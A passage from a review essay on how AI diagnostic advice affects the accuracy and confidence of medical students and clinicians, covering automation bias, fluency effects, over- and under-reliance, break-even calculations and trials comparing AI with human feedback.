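When the residents changed only their confidence, they seldom cited a new observation. They attributed 83.4% of these changes to "trust in AI over initial judgment" and only 5.5% to the AI drawing attention to a finding they had missed. When they changed the category, missed findings accounted for 36.6% of the reasons and trust in the AI for 32.4%.

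The 83.4% is hard to take at face value, because a resident who keeps a category hasn't trusted the AI *over* their initial judgment. The only other choices on the form were a missed finding and "other/unclear", so a resident who felt reassured because the AI agreed had no accurate option, and trust in the AI was the closest.

### An uncertain rise in confidence about autism

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ADIS, a tool that underlines sentences in a child's medical notes that match the official criteria for autism, then counts the criteria and suggests a decision. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees, ten of whom had not completed their medical training, each judged four real cases, two with ADIS and two without.

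Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.33 with ADIS and 1.09 without. Accuracy was 57% with ADIS (24 of 42 decisions) and 67% without (28 of 42). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that ADIS made diagnosis worse.

The rise in confidence is also less certain than Leroy and colleagues suggest in their discussion, where they call it significant. The p-value was .058, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if ADIS had no effect. The usual limit for significance is 5%. In their results, they call the difference a "strong trend", and the p-value is misprinted as 0.58.

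The researchers calculated this figure as if the 84 decisions were independent, but each participant made four of them, and a habitually confident person would give four high ratings. Everyone worked both with and without ADIS, so the researchers could have compared each participant's ratings in the two conditions, which might have made the evidence look stronger or weaker. Confidence probably rose, but the sample was too small to be sure.

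Almost all of the rise in confidence came from participants who had not completed their training. Their average confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15, while their correct decisions fell from 13 to 11 out of 20. The fully trained participants' confidence barely changed (1.45 to 1.50). This pattern fits the claim about AI-only learners, but the difference between the two groups was not significant either.

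When ADIS made a wrong suggestion, the untrained participants got every case wrong, at an average confidence of 1.25, but they made only four such decisions. One case gives an idea of how strongly the wrong suggestions may have influenced participants. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes saying that a child they called River had autism, and ADIS suggested that River did not. Two of the six people who saw this suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the notes without it.

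### When confidence and accuracy move in opposite directions

An older pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, gives a clearer example, from qualified doctors, of confidence rising without accuracy. General practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, then saw advice from a fictitious AI and could change their diagnoses. On everyday cases, where the advice was correct, accuracy rose by 13.2 points to 86.8%, and confidence rose by 12.7 points. On a second set with correct advice, accuracy rose by 16.5 points but confidence by only 1.5. On cases with wrong advice, accuracy fell by 24 points, yet confidence still rose by 5.7.

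Confidence rose in all three sets, but the size of the rise had little to do with how much the advice had helped. The doctors gained more confidence from advice that misled them than from one of the two sets of correct advice. They rated the same cases before and after the advice, so differences in personal habits can't explain this, though a second look at each case might explain part of the rise.

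### Fluent text and the feeling of understanding

Researchers have suggested several reasons why confidence rises when accuracy does not, most commonly fluency, meaning how easily a text reads. A reader who finds an explanation easy to follow may take this ease as a sign of having understood the case. Because this feeling of understanding depends on the writing, a wrong explanation can produce it as easily as a right one if it is equally well written.

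In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu, who led a study of AI help with skin conditions, says people may find an answer more believable because its explanation reads smoothly, even if the answer is wrong. Explanations from an LLM improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Both effects were larger than those of other kinds of help. If these figures are percentage points, the explanations raise overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

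MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that users were more confident in their wrong answers when they had an LLM's help, and that vague explanations were more convincing. Vague text gives readers less to check or disagree with, but it should have been less convincing if people judged explanations by their content.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* concluded that the format of false medical information can change how credible people find it. Experience with technology did not protect them, so young users can't rely on their familiarity with chatbots to keep them sceptical.

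Fluent explanations can mislead even readers who check the facts, because the errors are often in the reasoning. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of false statements by LLMs, cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which more than 64% of the errors came from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The misleading explanations in the trial by Teng and colleagues also drew wrong conclusions from accurate premises. A second-year student can look up whether a drug causes a dry cough, but will find it much harder to judge whether the cough is a good reason to prefer one diagnosis over four others.

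Their trial fits the fluency account well, since explanations of the same length and format raised confidence equally whether they were right or wrong. Misled students' confidence rose about as much when they rejected the AI's choice and answered correctly as when they answered incorrectly. If they had felt surer only because they were following the AI, they would have been less sure when they rejected its choice. This is weak evidence, however, because each student gave so few right answers.

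Fluent writing can't explain the mammography results, because BreastView gave the residents only a level of suspicion and some marks, with no written explanation. Of the 325 changes that affected only the residents' confidence, 200 came in readings where the program had reported no findings.

### Agreement and the feeling of confirmation

Those residents had already chosen a category when they saw the AI's output, so they could compare the two. Cîrlig and colleagues think the AI often acted as a "confirmatory influence". A resident who had judged a mammogram harmless saw that the program had found nothing either, and felt more confident.

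Becoming more confident when someone agrees is often reasonable. Suppose a student faces cases with two possible answers and is right 70% of the time, while the AI is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the student. The chance that the student is right when the two agree is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 90%

In 100 cases, the student and the AI would agree on 62, and the student would be right on 56 of those, or 90%. On the other 38, the student would be right on only 14, or 37%. A student whose confidence rises from 70% to 90% when the AI agrees should therefore let it fall to 37% when the AI disagrees, and would do better to switch answers in those cases. A student who keeps every first answer is still right in 70 of the 100 cases, so average confidence should not rise.

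People become overconfident if they accept reassurance and discount warnings. The residents' confidence ratings somewhat fit this pattern, with increases outnumbering decreases by more than six to one. That ratio alone doesn't show overconfidence, because many small increases can balance a few large decreases. But average confidence also rose, while exact agreement with the experts barely changed. Better recognition of suspicious breasts may have justified some of the rise, and some may have come from looking a second time.

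The calculation also assumes that the AI reaches its answer independently. If a student asks a chatbot "could this be pneumonia?", the reply may lean towards pneumonia, and that agreement is much weaker evidence for the diagnosis. Search engines can have the same effect. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, students who already had a disease in mind before searching Google focused on information that supported it and became more confident. Google made them more accurate overall, but their confidence in wrong diagnoses also rose.

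Confirmation by the AI doesn't fully explain the rise in confidence either. Many of the general practitioners abandoned a correct diagnosis after receiving wrong advice, so the advice must often have contradicted them. If agreement alone raised confidence, theirs should have fallen in those cases.

### Borrowed knowledge

A third explanation is that learners mistake the AI's work for their own knowledge. A student reads a clear account of why a patient has scurvy, understands it, and believes they could have made the diagnosis themselves. This mechanism would harm learners most, because students who think they already know something have no reason to study it.

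It also has the least evidence. The closest evidence comes from the students who used Google. When they could not recall a disease, they combined what they found with what they already knew, and their confidence rose. A student who does this may later struggle to tell which part came from the search. But the students were rating diagnoses they had made with Google's help, so their ratings did not measure how well they thought they could do without it.

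In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues using law-school logic problems, working with ChatGPT raised participants' opinion of the AI but not of their own ability. This counts against the idea that AI explanations make people more confident in themselves. But logic problems may be a poor guide to diagnosis, because the solution to one teaches little that helps with the next, whereas an explanation of a disease contains facts that a student can remember and count as learned.

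Trust in the adviser could explain much of what the other accounts try to explain. A student who would otherwise guess, and who believes the AI is usually right, has good reason to feel surer after seeing its answer, even without an illusion of understanding. The general practitioners who gave up correct diagnoses may have felt surer for the same reason. Researchers could separate trust from fluency by giving one group only the AI's answer and another the answer with an explanation. They could detect borrowed knowledge by asking learners who have worked with the AI to predict their scores on an unaided test, then giving them the test. If those learners predicted 80% and scored 50%, while equally able classmates who had studied without AI predicted 55%, they would have mistaken the AI's knowledge for their own.

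## How wrong advice is accepted, and by whom

A student who trusts an AI because it is usually right will sometimes accept its wrong advice. To measure how often this happens, researchers commonly ask participants to diagnose each case alone, then show them the AI's advice and ask for a final answer. The advice is wrong in some cases. Many researchers write the wrong advice themselves, while others use errors made by a working model.

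### Four outcomes

After seeing the AI's advice, a participant can keep or abandon a right answer, or correct or keep a wrong one. Average accuracy rises whenever corrected answers outnumber abandoned right ones, so it can rise even when the advice misleads some participants.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted all four outcomes among 46 physicians in dermatology, three of them residents. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of CORA, an LLM system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. CORA's wrong answers were mistakes it actually made, not errors planted by the researchers. The published counts also let readers calculate how often CORA was right for each outcome.

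| Outcome | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | 467 | 31 | 498 |
| Right answer abandoned | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Wrong answer corrected | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Wrong answer kept | 61 | 44 | 105 |
| All answers | 644 | 92 | 736 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When CORA was wrong, the physicians abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers (35%), which is over-reliance. When CORA was right, they kept 61 of their 171 wrong answers (36%), which is under-reliance. If they had copied every answer from CORA, they would have abandoned all 48 right answers and kept none of the 171 wrong ones, so they were using some judgment.

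In six cases, physicians changed a correct answer even though CORA agreed with it. People sometimes change their minds when they look at a case again, so the AI didn't cause every change.

The four outcomes also miss one kind of over-reliance. If a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, the case counts as "wrong answer kept". On questions with many possible answers, people can follow a lot of bad advice without becoming less accurate.

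### Students compared with qualified staff

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Participants judged whether X-rays of hands and arms were abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its verdict and a confidence percentage. The AI was a real model that had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. It classed one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

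The students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. The qualified radiographers' accuracy rose by 14.7 points and fell by 4.3. The students also said more often that the AI had changed their minds, in 32.7% of responses compared with 19.3% for the radiographers.

The difference between the groups was statistically significant for how often they changed their minds, but not for accuracy. The losses are based on only 53 final answers from students and 39 from radiographers. Participants gave their first answers on single images and their final answer on the whole examination, so some of the change may come from seeing all the views together.

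In a larger Swedish experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, 73 medical students and 186 primary care physicians looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and chose between a normal ear, an acute infection and fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made these up to favour the right diagnosis on 18 photographs (86%) and a wrong one on three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

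The researchers measured automation bias with an index on which values above 1 mean the AI misled people. The index was 1.4 for students and fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years of practice. The researchers concluded that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group.

However, their accuracy figures contradict this. On the three photographs with wrong advice, the students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%, and the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%. The physicians lost slightly more percentage points, but the students lost a larger share of their initial accuracy (about half, compared with about a third). The experienced group had only 34 physicians, who gave about 100 answers on these photographs. Experience seems to have given some protection, but far from complete protection.

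The participants became more overconfident on those three photographs because their overall accuracy fell from 41% to 25% while their average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6.

The skin study described by MIT and Columbia University seems to give the clearest evidence that expertise protects people from wrong AI advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, as reported in the study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The laypeople judged whether each of 12 images showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and did much worse when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when it was wrong, and MIT reports that clinicians "caught AI errors".

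But the two groups had different tasks. The physicians had to name the disease from a photograph, with 34 conditions among the possible answers. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers to abandon. Replacing a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis wouldn't lower their accuracy, so a physician who did this would look as resistant as one who rejected the advice. The physicians may well have caught some errors, but stable accuracy at such a low level isn't evidence that they did.

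The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. They called participants "deferential" if their only right answers were on images where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Suppose two laypeople ignore the AI completely, and each sees two images that the AI gets wrong. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance of missing both images, while someone who is right 80% of the time has a 4% chance. The weaker person is four times as likely to count as deferential, though neither followed any advice. MIT reports that the most deferential users were the worst performers without AI, but at least part of that link comes from how deference is defined.

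Two studies of breast imaging also found that experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap between each group's two figures combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, so it is larger than the harm alone.

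*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents in a simulation and found that those with more training were far less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small and the cases were written descriptions, so the true effect could be much weaker.

### The break-even point

Whether imperfect advice raises or lowers average accuracy depends on how often it is right. If the AI in the radiography study were right on a share *p* of cases, and students reacted to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, the expected change in their accuracy would be

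13.0*p* − 9.6(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* = 9.6 / 22.6 ≈ 0.425, so the students would gain on average from any AI that was right more than 42.5% of the time. The threshold is low partly because the students' own first answers were right only about half the time, which left fewer correct answers for wrong advice to change.

The same calculation gives higher break-even points in the other studies.

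| Group | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong | Break-even accuracy | Actual AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student radiographers | +13.0 | −9.6 | 42% | 57% |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 | −4.3 | 23% | 57% |
| Medical students, eardrums | +14 | −18 | 56% | 86% |
| Most experienced physicians, eardrums | +16 | −20 | 56% | 86% |
| Physicians using CORA | +16.1 | −18.5 | 53% | 88% |

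In all five groups, the AI was accurate enough to help on average. The misled students in the trial by Teng and colleagues could not benefit from their AI, because it was always wrong.

The calculation is less reliable at accuracies far from the one the researchers tested. Students would probably trust an AI less if it were wrong on most cases, and check it less if it were right on 99% of them, so the gains and losses would change with *p*.

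A more general version shows why good doctors need better advice than weak ones. Suppose a person is right on a share *a* of cases alone, accepts right advice after a wrong answer with probability *r*, and abandons a right answer after wrong advice with probability *w*. If their own accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, the expected change is

*p*(1 − *a*)*r* − (1 − *p*)*aw*

For someone who copies every answer, *r* and *w* are both 1 and the change is *p* − *a*, so copying helps whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. The physicians using CORA were more selective, with *r* about 0.64 and *w* about 0.35. At those rates, a student who is right half the time would benefit from any AI that is right on more than 36% of cases, but a specialist who is right 90% of the time would need one that is right on more than 83%.

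This may explain why the experienced physicians in the eardrum study lost as many points as the students. They kept a larger share of their right answers, but they had more right answers to begin with.

### Harm behind a positive average

With the AI, the radiography students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but only because they raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on healthy limbs rose from 39.9% to 50.0%, while on examinations with an abnormality it fell from 63.3% to 59.9%, meaning they missed slightly more injuries. A missed fracture is usually a worse mistake than a false alarm, so the patients may have been no better off. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but the overall average would have hidden them even if they were large and certain.

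A more accurate AI would raise students' average accuracy, but its wrong advice could still mislead them. Suppose an AI were right on 950 of 1,000 cases and students reacted to it as they did in this study. They would gain about 124 right answers on those 950 cases and lose about five on the other 50, raising their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. But if the 50 patients the AI got wrong shared a rare disease or an unusual set of symptoms, the AI would make diagnoses worse for that group, and an examiner who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice.

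AI errors do tend to cluster in this way. Xu and colleagues found that the images on which people did better than the AI showed atypical symptoms or unexpected features. A teacher would want students to learn to recognize these cases, but students who have learned to diagnose only with the AI will have the same weaknesses it does.

### Errors that qualified doctors accept

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that hospital clinicians diagnosed less accurately when a deliberately biased AI advised them. Researchers have since studied whether doctors do better when they know more about AI, can check its sources or can see what happens to their patients.

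*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians could choose whether to consult an LLM. All of its suggestions were correct for one group, but the researchers had planted some wrong ones for the other. The group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% and the other group 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment.

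Wrong advice still lowered these physicians' scores after the course, but all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. The trial also had no group working without an LLM, so even the physicians who received some wrong suggestions may have scored higher than they would have alone.

The CORA experiment tested whether citations help physicians judge an answer. Before giving their final answers, the physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34.0% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they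 thought one did.

Trusting an answer with a supporting source is generally sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians had no further warning and gave up a right answer about two times in three. The numbers are small. The physicians also judged the support themselves, and those already leaning towards CORA's answer may have read the source more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

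Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, went further by letting doctors see the outcomes of their decisions. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

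In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, and their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was zero. The physicians still rated it at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

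The physicians could have discovered that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and the recovery rate was about the same in both groups. But following the AI's advice made it harder to find out how well the drug worked, because the average participant left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug.

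The AI labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, but they probably don't explain the belief that a useless drug worked. People tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and neither experiment included a group without AI labels, which would have shown how strong this tendency was on its own. The physicians were also online volunteers who reported their own profession, and they knew nothing about the disease. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system is partly reasonable in that situation.

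Still, the result matters for AI-only learners because it suggests that seeing whether patients get better or worse may not teach them to recognize bad advice. These physicians saw the outcome of all 60 decisions within seconds, far more feedback than a ward offers, and they still believed the labels. People can't tell from an outcome alone what went wrong, and they have to compare many outcomes to spot a pattern.

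### Rejecting advice that was right

Someone who never follows wrong advice may simply never follow advice. This costs accuracy too, and in some studies it costs more than over-reliance.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 doctors who examined videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 1,034 pairs of answers, the doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong AI advice only 20 times. They gave a wrong final diagnosis despite correct AI advice 165 times, mostly because they kept a wrong first answer.

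By the published counts, the AI was right in 85% of these cases, while the doctors were right in 69% without it and 74% with it. If they had copied every AI answer, they would have gained about 16 points instead of 6. In later interviews, many of the doctors couldn't give a specific reason for ignoring the AI and said its advice "did not feel right".

The physicians using CORA would also have scored higher by always following its advice. CORA was right on 87.5% of their questions, five percentage points more than they were with its help. In the eardrum study, when the advice was right, participants failed to correct about half of their wrong answers (746 of 1,530). That figure is approximate because the published counts imply a final accuracy of 70%, while the study reports 75%.

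Always copying the AI would have raised the doctors' scores on these test cases, but it would also have removed the only check on the AI's mistakes. The physicians using CORA kept 31 right answers when it was wrong, and they would have lost all of them by copying. If those were the cases in which a mistake would do the most harm, copying could be worse for patients even with a higher score. Students who copy would also get no practice in making a diagnosis.

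Low trust doesn't guarantee good judgment. In the eardrum study, students were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice, according to the study's indices. A student who can't tell good advice from bad will make both mistakes, and a general warning to be more sceptical would lead them to follow less wrong advice but reject more right advice.

The endoscopy doctors' confidence did not help them tell whether they had changed a diagnosis for better or worse. On a scale from 0 to 9, their average confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 when they corrected a wrong diagnosis, and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one. The second increase was based on 31 cases and was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the doctors felt less sure after these changes.

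### Planted errors and real ones

The share of wrong advice varies widely between experiments. The planted share was 14% in the eardrum study, 17% in the melanoma task and 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The working models were wrong on 12.5% of the questions for CORA, 15% of the endoscopy cases and 43% of the X-ray examinations. MAI-DxO was wrong on about one in six hard written cases, which is in the same range, so most of the planted rates are realistic for difficult cases. They are probably too high for everyday cases, because a good model should make fewer mistakes on those.

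A high error rate in a study exaggerates the total harm, because participants see more wrong advice than they would in practice. But it may also make each wrong suggestion less persuasive, because people notice that the AI is unreliable. In the radiography study, students' average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 after only three examinations, although nobody told them which answers were right. A student whose AI had been right for two months would probably be less suspicious. Dratsch and colleagues imitated such a period of reliable advice by making the first ten suggestions right, which may be part of why the later wrong ones misled so many radiologists.

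The difficulty of the cases matters as much as the number of errors. Before seeing any advice, participants in the eardrum study were right on 41% of the photographs that later came with wrong advice, compared with 67% of the others. AI errors are hardest to catch on cases that people also find hard. A real AI makes some errors like these, but it also fails on cases that people find easy, and students would probably reject more of the wrong advice on the easy cases.

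Researchers can also make an AI look better than it is. For the physicians' skin task, Xu and colleagues chose images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. The model's real accuracy, averaged across the study's four main diseases, was 48%. The physicians' gain of 21.5 points therefore shows how much an AI with the higher accuracy could help them, and this model would have helped them less in a clinic.

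Testing people at realistic error rates requires many answers. If an AI is wrong on 2% of cases, a participant who sees 12 images will usually see no errors, and researchers need 5,000 answers to observe 100 reactions to wrong advice. They plant more errors to keep the experiments short, so none of these studies measured how readily a student accepts the first wrong suggestion after hundreds of right ones.

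## What human feedback adds to AI help

A student who has had hundreds of good suggestions from an AI may accept a bad one and never find out. A teacher who knows the right diagnosis can point out the mistake.

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have found that learners who used only AI were both less accurate and more confident than learners who also had human feedback. The evidence for this claim comes from studies that each tested part of it.

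Recent reviews show that researchers have rarely made the comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* bases its main findings on nine studies of physicians and AI, none of which had a group with human feedback. *A Rapid Systematic Review of AI‐Generated and Human‐Generated Real‐Time Feedback* found nine studies of feedback in nursing education, only two of which tested feedback from an AI. Kondo, Donkers and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students’ Clinical Clerkship Logs* that most comparisons of AI and human feedback took place in classrooms or simulations. They add that supervising physicians on real wards often lack the time to write useful comments. A student on a ward may therefore learn in much the same way as an AI-only learner, even with a supervisor.

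### What a correction tells a learner

Students often don't find out that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient goes home or moves to another ward. Staal and colleagues point out that people often take the absence of feedback as a sign that they were right. An AI can make this lack of feedback more misleading, because the student has also read a convincing argument for the diagnosis.

Suppose a student sees 20 patients, follows the AI's advice every time and feels 95% sure of each diagnosis. The AI is right about 16 patients and wrong about four. Without feedback, the student can't tell the four mistakes from the 16 right answers. If a teacher says which four were wrong, the student learns that 95% was too high and can say 80% in future. That corrects the overconfidence, but the student still doesn't know which of the next 20 answers to doubt.

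To know which of the AI's answers to doubt, the student has to find out why the four diagnoses were wrong. Perhaps the AI ignored the patient's medicines each time. A student who learns this can stay confident in most of its answers but doubt them when a drug might explain the symptoms. In principle, learning only whether answers were right can correct a student's average confidence, while an explanation can also help the student tell right answers from wrong ones.

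### The Dutch X-ray experiment

Staal and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback, without any AI, on medical interns in the Netherlands. They randomly assigned 125 interns to three groups, and 116 finished. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and saw each image again after answering. The first group received no further information, the second learned whether their answer was right, and the third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognize it. They all then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

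The table gives the results of that final test, with confidence converted to a percentage in the way Staal and colleagues did it.

| Feedback during practice | Right diagnoses | Mean confidence | Gap | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 | 0.19 |

Feedback clearly improved accuracy, but the evidence that it improved calibration is weaker. The R² values of 0.05 and 0.19 correspond to correlations between confidence and accuracy of about 0.22 and 0.44. The difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance, because the two groups had only 45 and 42 interns.

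Staal and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the improvement came from interns judging themselves better or simply reading X-rays better. An intern who is guessing at every image has no knowledge on which to base confidence. Once some interns have learned to recognize a collapsed lung, they get more answers right and know that they can do it, so confidence and accuracy rise together even if nobody has become more self-critical. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the trained interns harder X-rays, so that both groups had the same accuracy, and then comparing their confidence.

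Telling interns only "right" or "wrong" helped them almost as much as a full explanation, and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. This may be because there were only five possible answers, and interns who made a mistake saw the image again and could work out which of the other four fitted best. The list of possible diseases is much longer on a ward, so a student who hears only "wrong" there learns far less about which diagnosis is right.

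Feedback did not help with the difficult X-rays, where R² was 0.01 or 0.02 in all three groups. But the final test had only two difficult images, so each intern could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. Staal and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar finding, that feedback on results improved calibration on easy cases but not on difficult ones. If that pattern is real, feedback may not improve AI users' calibration on difficult cases, where AI errors also tend to occur.

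The interns without feedback scored lowest, which fits the claim about AI-only learners. They made up 19 of the 32 lowest-scoring interns, and those 32 were overconfident on average. But the interns without feedback were less confident than those who received it. Feedback raised confidence by about 6.5 points because the interns who received it had improved and were partly aware of that.

The same may happen when students also have an AI. Teng and colleagues showed that AI explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy, but nobody seems to have compared that rise with the rise from good teaching. A trial could find that students with both an AI and a teacher are the most confident, and justifiably so, while students with only an AI are the most *over*confident. That result would justify the worry about AI-only learners, even though the claim as worded would be false.

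The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the feedback has to come from a person. The interns completed an online questionnaire that displayed corrections the researchers had prepared in advance. No teacher watched them, asked how they had reached an answer or noticed that they sounded too sure.

### A human adviser in place of the AI

Two experiments gave some students help from an AI and others help from a person. Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2024) published the protocol for one of them, *Effects of interacting with a large language model*, which was led from Bern with fourth-year students in Berlin. They planned to randomly assign 158 students to consult either ChatGPT or a human coach called "Toni" by typed chat. Two junior doctors played Toni, both recent medical graduates only about two years ahead of the students.

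Each student would diagnose two emergency cases, chosen because a second disease was a strong alternative to the correct diagnosis. In one, the choice was between a heart attack and a blood clot in the lungs, and in the other, between a stroke and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Half the students in each group would first read a short text about three common causes of diagnostic error (too little knowledge, settling on an answer too early, and overconfidence), with examples of questions to ask the coach.

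The researchers planned to measure both accuracy and confidence, so this is one of the few designs that could show whether students feel surer after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a person. However, a protocol contains no results, and this design leaves part of the question open. Toni advises students while they are still working on the case, as ChatGPT does, and the debriefing comes at a later date. The experiment therefore compares two advisers, but no group has both or neither. Two cases per student are also too few to show whether a given student can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

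In *ChatGPT Versus Expert Feedback on Clinical Reasoning Questions*, Çiçek, Ülker and colleagues randomly assigned 129 first-year students to receive feedback from either ChatGPT or experts on three practice tests about urinary tract infections. Overall performance was similar, but expert feedback worked better for complicated cases. Doctors also use "complicated" as a technical term for urinary infections in patients with an added risk, such as a blocked urinary tract, so the experts' advantage may apply to a particular kind of infection rather than to difficult cases in general.

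The students who received ChatGPT's feedback became significantly more critical of AI during the trial. This counts against the idea that people who use an AI without a teacher inevitably come to trust it more. The students may have noticed weak or vague comments on their own. But a student can be critical of AI in general without doubting a particular wrong answer.

### A tutor alongside the AI

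The closest match to the missing trial comes from Sri Lanka. Randombage, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, studied 87 final-year students who used ChatGPT to learn about an obstetrics topic. A tutor guided 59 of them through a 90-minute session, supplying prompts and helping them interpret and criticize the replies. The other 28 used ChatGPT on their own. Everyone answered the same ten multiple-choice questions before and after the session.

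The median score rose from 4 to 7. The students with a tutor gained slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Randombage and colleagues report an effect size (Hedges' g) of 0.36, so the groups' average gains differed by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much students vary. They call this a small-to-moderate advantage for tutor guidance.

That description is too favorable. A trial would need about 120 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36. The published figures are also inconsistent. With groups of this size and similar variation in each, the reported test statistic (t = 1.07) implies an effect of about 0.25. The reported p-value of 0.144 matches a test only for a benefit of tutoring, while the usual test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.29.

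The researchers formed the groups by rotation schedule, availability and willingness to take part rather than at random, so the students with a tutor may have differed from the others at the outset. Randombage and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may also come from students having seen the questions before, since the same ten appeared twice.

The study's main conclusion is that tutoring improves satisfaction and engagement more than immediate knowledge. But it reports the survey results as a single set of averages, with no separate figures for students who worked alone, so their answers can't be compared with those of tutored students. Eighty students answered the survey, although only 59 were in the tutor-guided group. On average, students rated their trust in the AI's accuracy at a moderate 3.27 out of 5. This could reflect the tutor's warnings, or the students may have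 already felt that way. The study did not measure how sure students were of each answer, so it can't show whether the tutor reduced overconfidence.

In a 2025 trial, Giglio and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal randomized students to similar conditions in a surgical simulator. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the trial. Thirty students had an AI tutor, 29 had a human tutor and 28 had both. The AI tutor gave spoken instructions while the student operated, and the same software scored the results. Higher scores meant more expert performance. Students with a human tutor averaged −0.20 and students with the AI tutor −0.32. Any bias in the scoring would probably have favoured the students the software had coached, so the human tutors' advantage is a little more convincing than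 its size suggests.

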